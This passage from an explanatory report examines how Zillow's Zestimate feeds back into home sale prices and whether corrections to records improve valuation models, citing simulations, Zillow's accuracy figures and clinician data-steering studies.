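| Asking price | +$14,660 |
| Estimate after listing | +$28,283 |
| Sale price in the simulation | +$2,291 |
| Sale price if it also depends on the asking price | +$16,057 |

The estimate gets worse after listing because the simulation adds the response to the asking price on top of the original error. The last row includes an effect that the simulation leaves out. In the researchers' regression, a 1% higher asking price goes with a 0.939% higher sale price. Features such as a good kitchen raise both prices and probably explain some of that link, so the last row is likely too high.

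Even at that level, the error shrinks by about a fifth each round. If new estimates copied the latest sale prices, the error would fall from $20,000 to about $16,100, then to $12,900, and to about $2,200 after ten rounds. Homes in Boston and Pittsburgh took a little over ten weeks from listing to closing, so ten rounds would take about two years. The omission doesn't change the conclusion that errors fade, but they could fade more slowly than in the simulation.

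An error that recurs at every retraining is more serious. Suppose a persistent flaw in the records makes each new model's values 1% higher than the prices it learned from. If 80% of the model's error passes into sale prices, the model's values end up 5% too high and prices 4% too high. Anyone who compares the two will see an error of only 1%. If just 15% of the error passes into prices, the model's values end up about 1.2% too high. Random audits of the records matter more when people follow the estimates closely, because comparing estimates with sale prices then shows less of the error.

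Fu and colleagues also looked for fading in real data. When the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, homes already on the market sold for unexpectedly high prices in some ZIP codes and unexpectedly low prices in others. Among homes listed in May and June, those in the first group of ZIP codes sold for about 5% more than those in the second. For homes listed in July and August, the gap was about 3% and no longer statistically significant, and by the end of the year it had disappeared. These results are consistent with the simulation, but the gap could have faded even if the Zestimate had no influence.

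Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a theoretical model. They agree that mistakes on individual homes fade, but are concerned that the algorithm looks more accurate than it is when prices follow its estimates. It then reports a narrower range around each value, people trust it more, and prices follow it even more closely. In the extreme case, sale prices match the estimates and neither reflects what buyers would otherwise have paid. The simulation by Fu and colleagues could not produce this result because it kept the responses fixed.

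The housing market seems far from that extreme. Malik and Manzoor estimate from Zillow's data that a $10,000 higher Zestimate raises the expected sale price by about $1,500. They also found a hint of overconfidence in Zillow's estimates. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average width of its published range grew from 22.7% to 24.7%, even though its average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. The earlier ranges may have been too narrow, though Malik and Manzoor say this does not confirm their theory.

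The remedies considered all involve showing estimates to fewer people, which would limit the estimates' benefits. According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a later study found that the Zestimate makes the market more efficient, with the largest benefits in low-income neighbourhoods.

### Measured gains

Zillow has collected corrections from owners for longer than almost anyone, but its published figures do not show how much those corrections improve its valuations. Zillow (2008) announced a 12% improvement in accuracy after owners had updated the details of more than a million homes, but it had also introduced a new algorithm. In 2011, another new algorithm cut the median error from 12.7% to 8.5%. Zillow's *Upgrading the Zestimate* credits information from users with helping to extend coverage from 72 million homes to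 97 million, but does not separate that information's effect on accuracy from the algorithm's. By 2015, users had updated the details of more than 50 million homes, according to Zillow's *Homeowners Can Now Change Their Home Facts, Watch Zestimate Update Immediately* (2015).

Zillow could fairly easily measure whether edits to a home's facts make its estimates more accurate. For each edited home that later sold, it could calculate one estimate from the old facts and another from the new ones, and see which was closer to the sale price. To measure whether the edits improve the next model, it could train one version with them and one without, then test both on the same later sales.

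Assessors have similar gaps in their evidence. IAAO's *Standard on Mass Appraisal of Real Property* (2025) states that accurate values depend "first and foremost" on complete and accurate data, and that collecting and maintaining data is usually the most expensive part of the work. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) finds that adding information to assessment models generally makes them more accurate and fairer. That supports collecting more features but does not show what an office gains by correcting the data it already has.

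The closest measured example comes from medicine. In *EXMOS* (2024), 70 healthcare workers tried to improve a model that predicts diabetes, using the records of 768 women. They had 15 minutes to change the training data, for instance by excluding a feature or limiting its range, and could retrain the model as often as they liked. One group saw SHAP values and decision rules, another saw information about the quality and spread of the data, and a third saw both. Of the 18 people who saw both, 89% ended with a more accurate model. In the other two groups, 59% and 40% did.

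The gain was probably smaller than these results suggest. Participants saw the model's test accuracy after each attempt, and the researchers told them to keep their best version. If every change had an even chance of raising the score by luck, 94% of people would see an improvement within four tries. The study also had no comparison group without explanations. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests whether AI models can stand in for people in such experiments, warns that the ranking of the three displays may be fragile because the differences between the groups were small.

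Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, ran a similar test with 74 people, who all saw explanations of both kinds. Half of them edited the training data by hand, and the rest chose from automatic corrections. The model improved for 84% of the first group and 67% of the second. Across all attempts, 71% of the manual changes raised the model's accuracy, compared with 51% of the automatic ones. The per-attempt figures are better evidence that the experts' knowledge helped, because they do not depend on keeping the best of several tries.

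But the experts in both studies filtered the data rather than correcting facts about individual patients. They could exclude a record with an obviously wrong blood pressure of zero, but they could not find out the patient's real blood pressure. The equivalent for houses would be to drop every home listed with no bathrooms, without visiting any of them to check. This filtering can improve a model, but it cannot catch plausible errors, such as a house with two bathrooms that is listed with one.

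No published valuation study appears to have tested whether explanations lead reviewers to correct records and whether those corrections then improve the model. Cook County's assessor, who already publishes the model and records analysts' changes, could run such a study. The office could show explanations to a randomly chosen half of its analysts and give each half a random set of homes to check. It could then train one model on each half's corrected records and a third on the original records, and compare all three on later sales of homes that nobody had picked for review.
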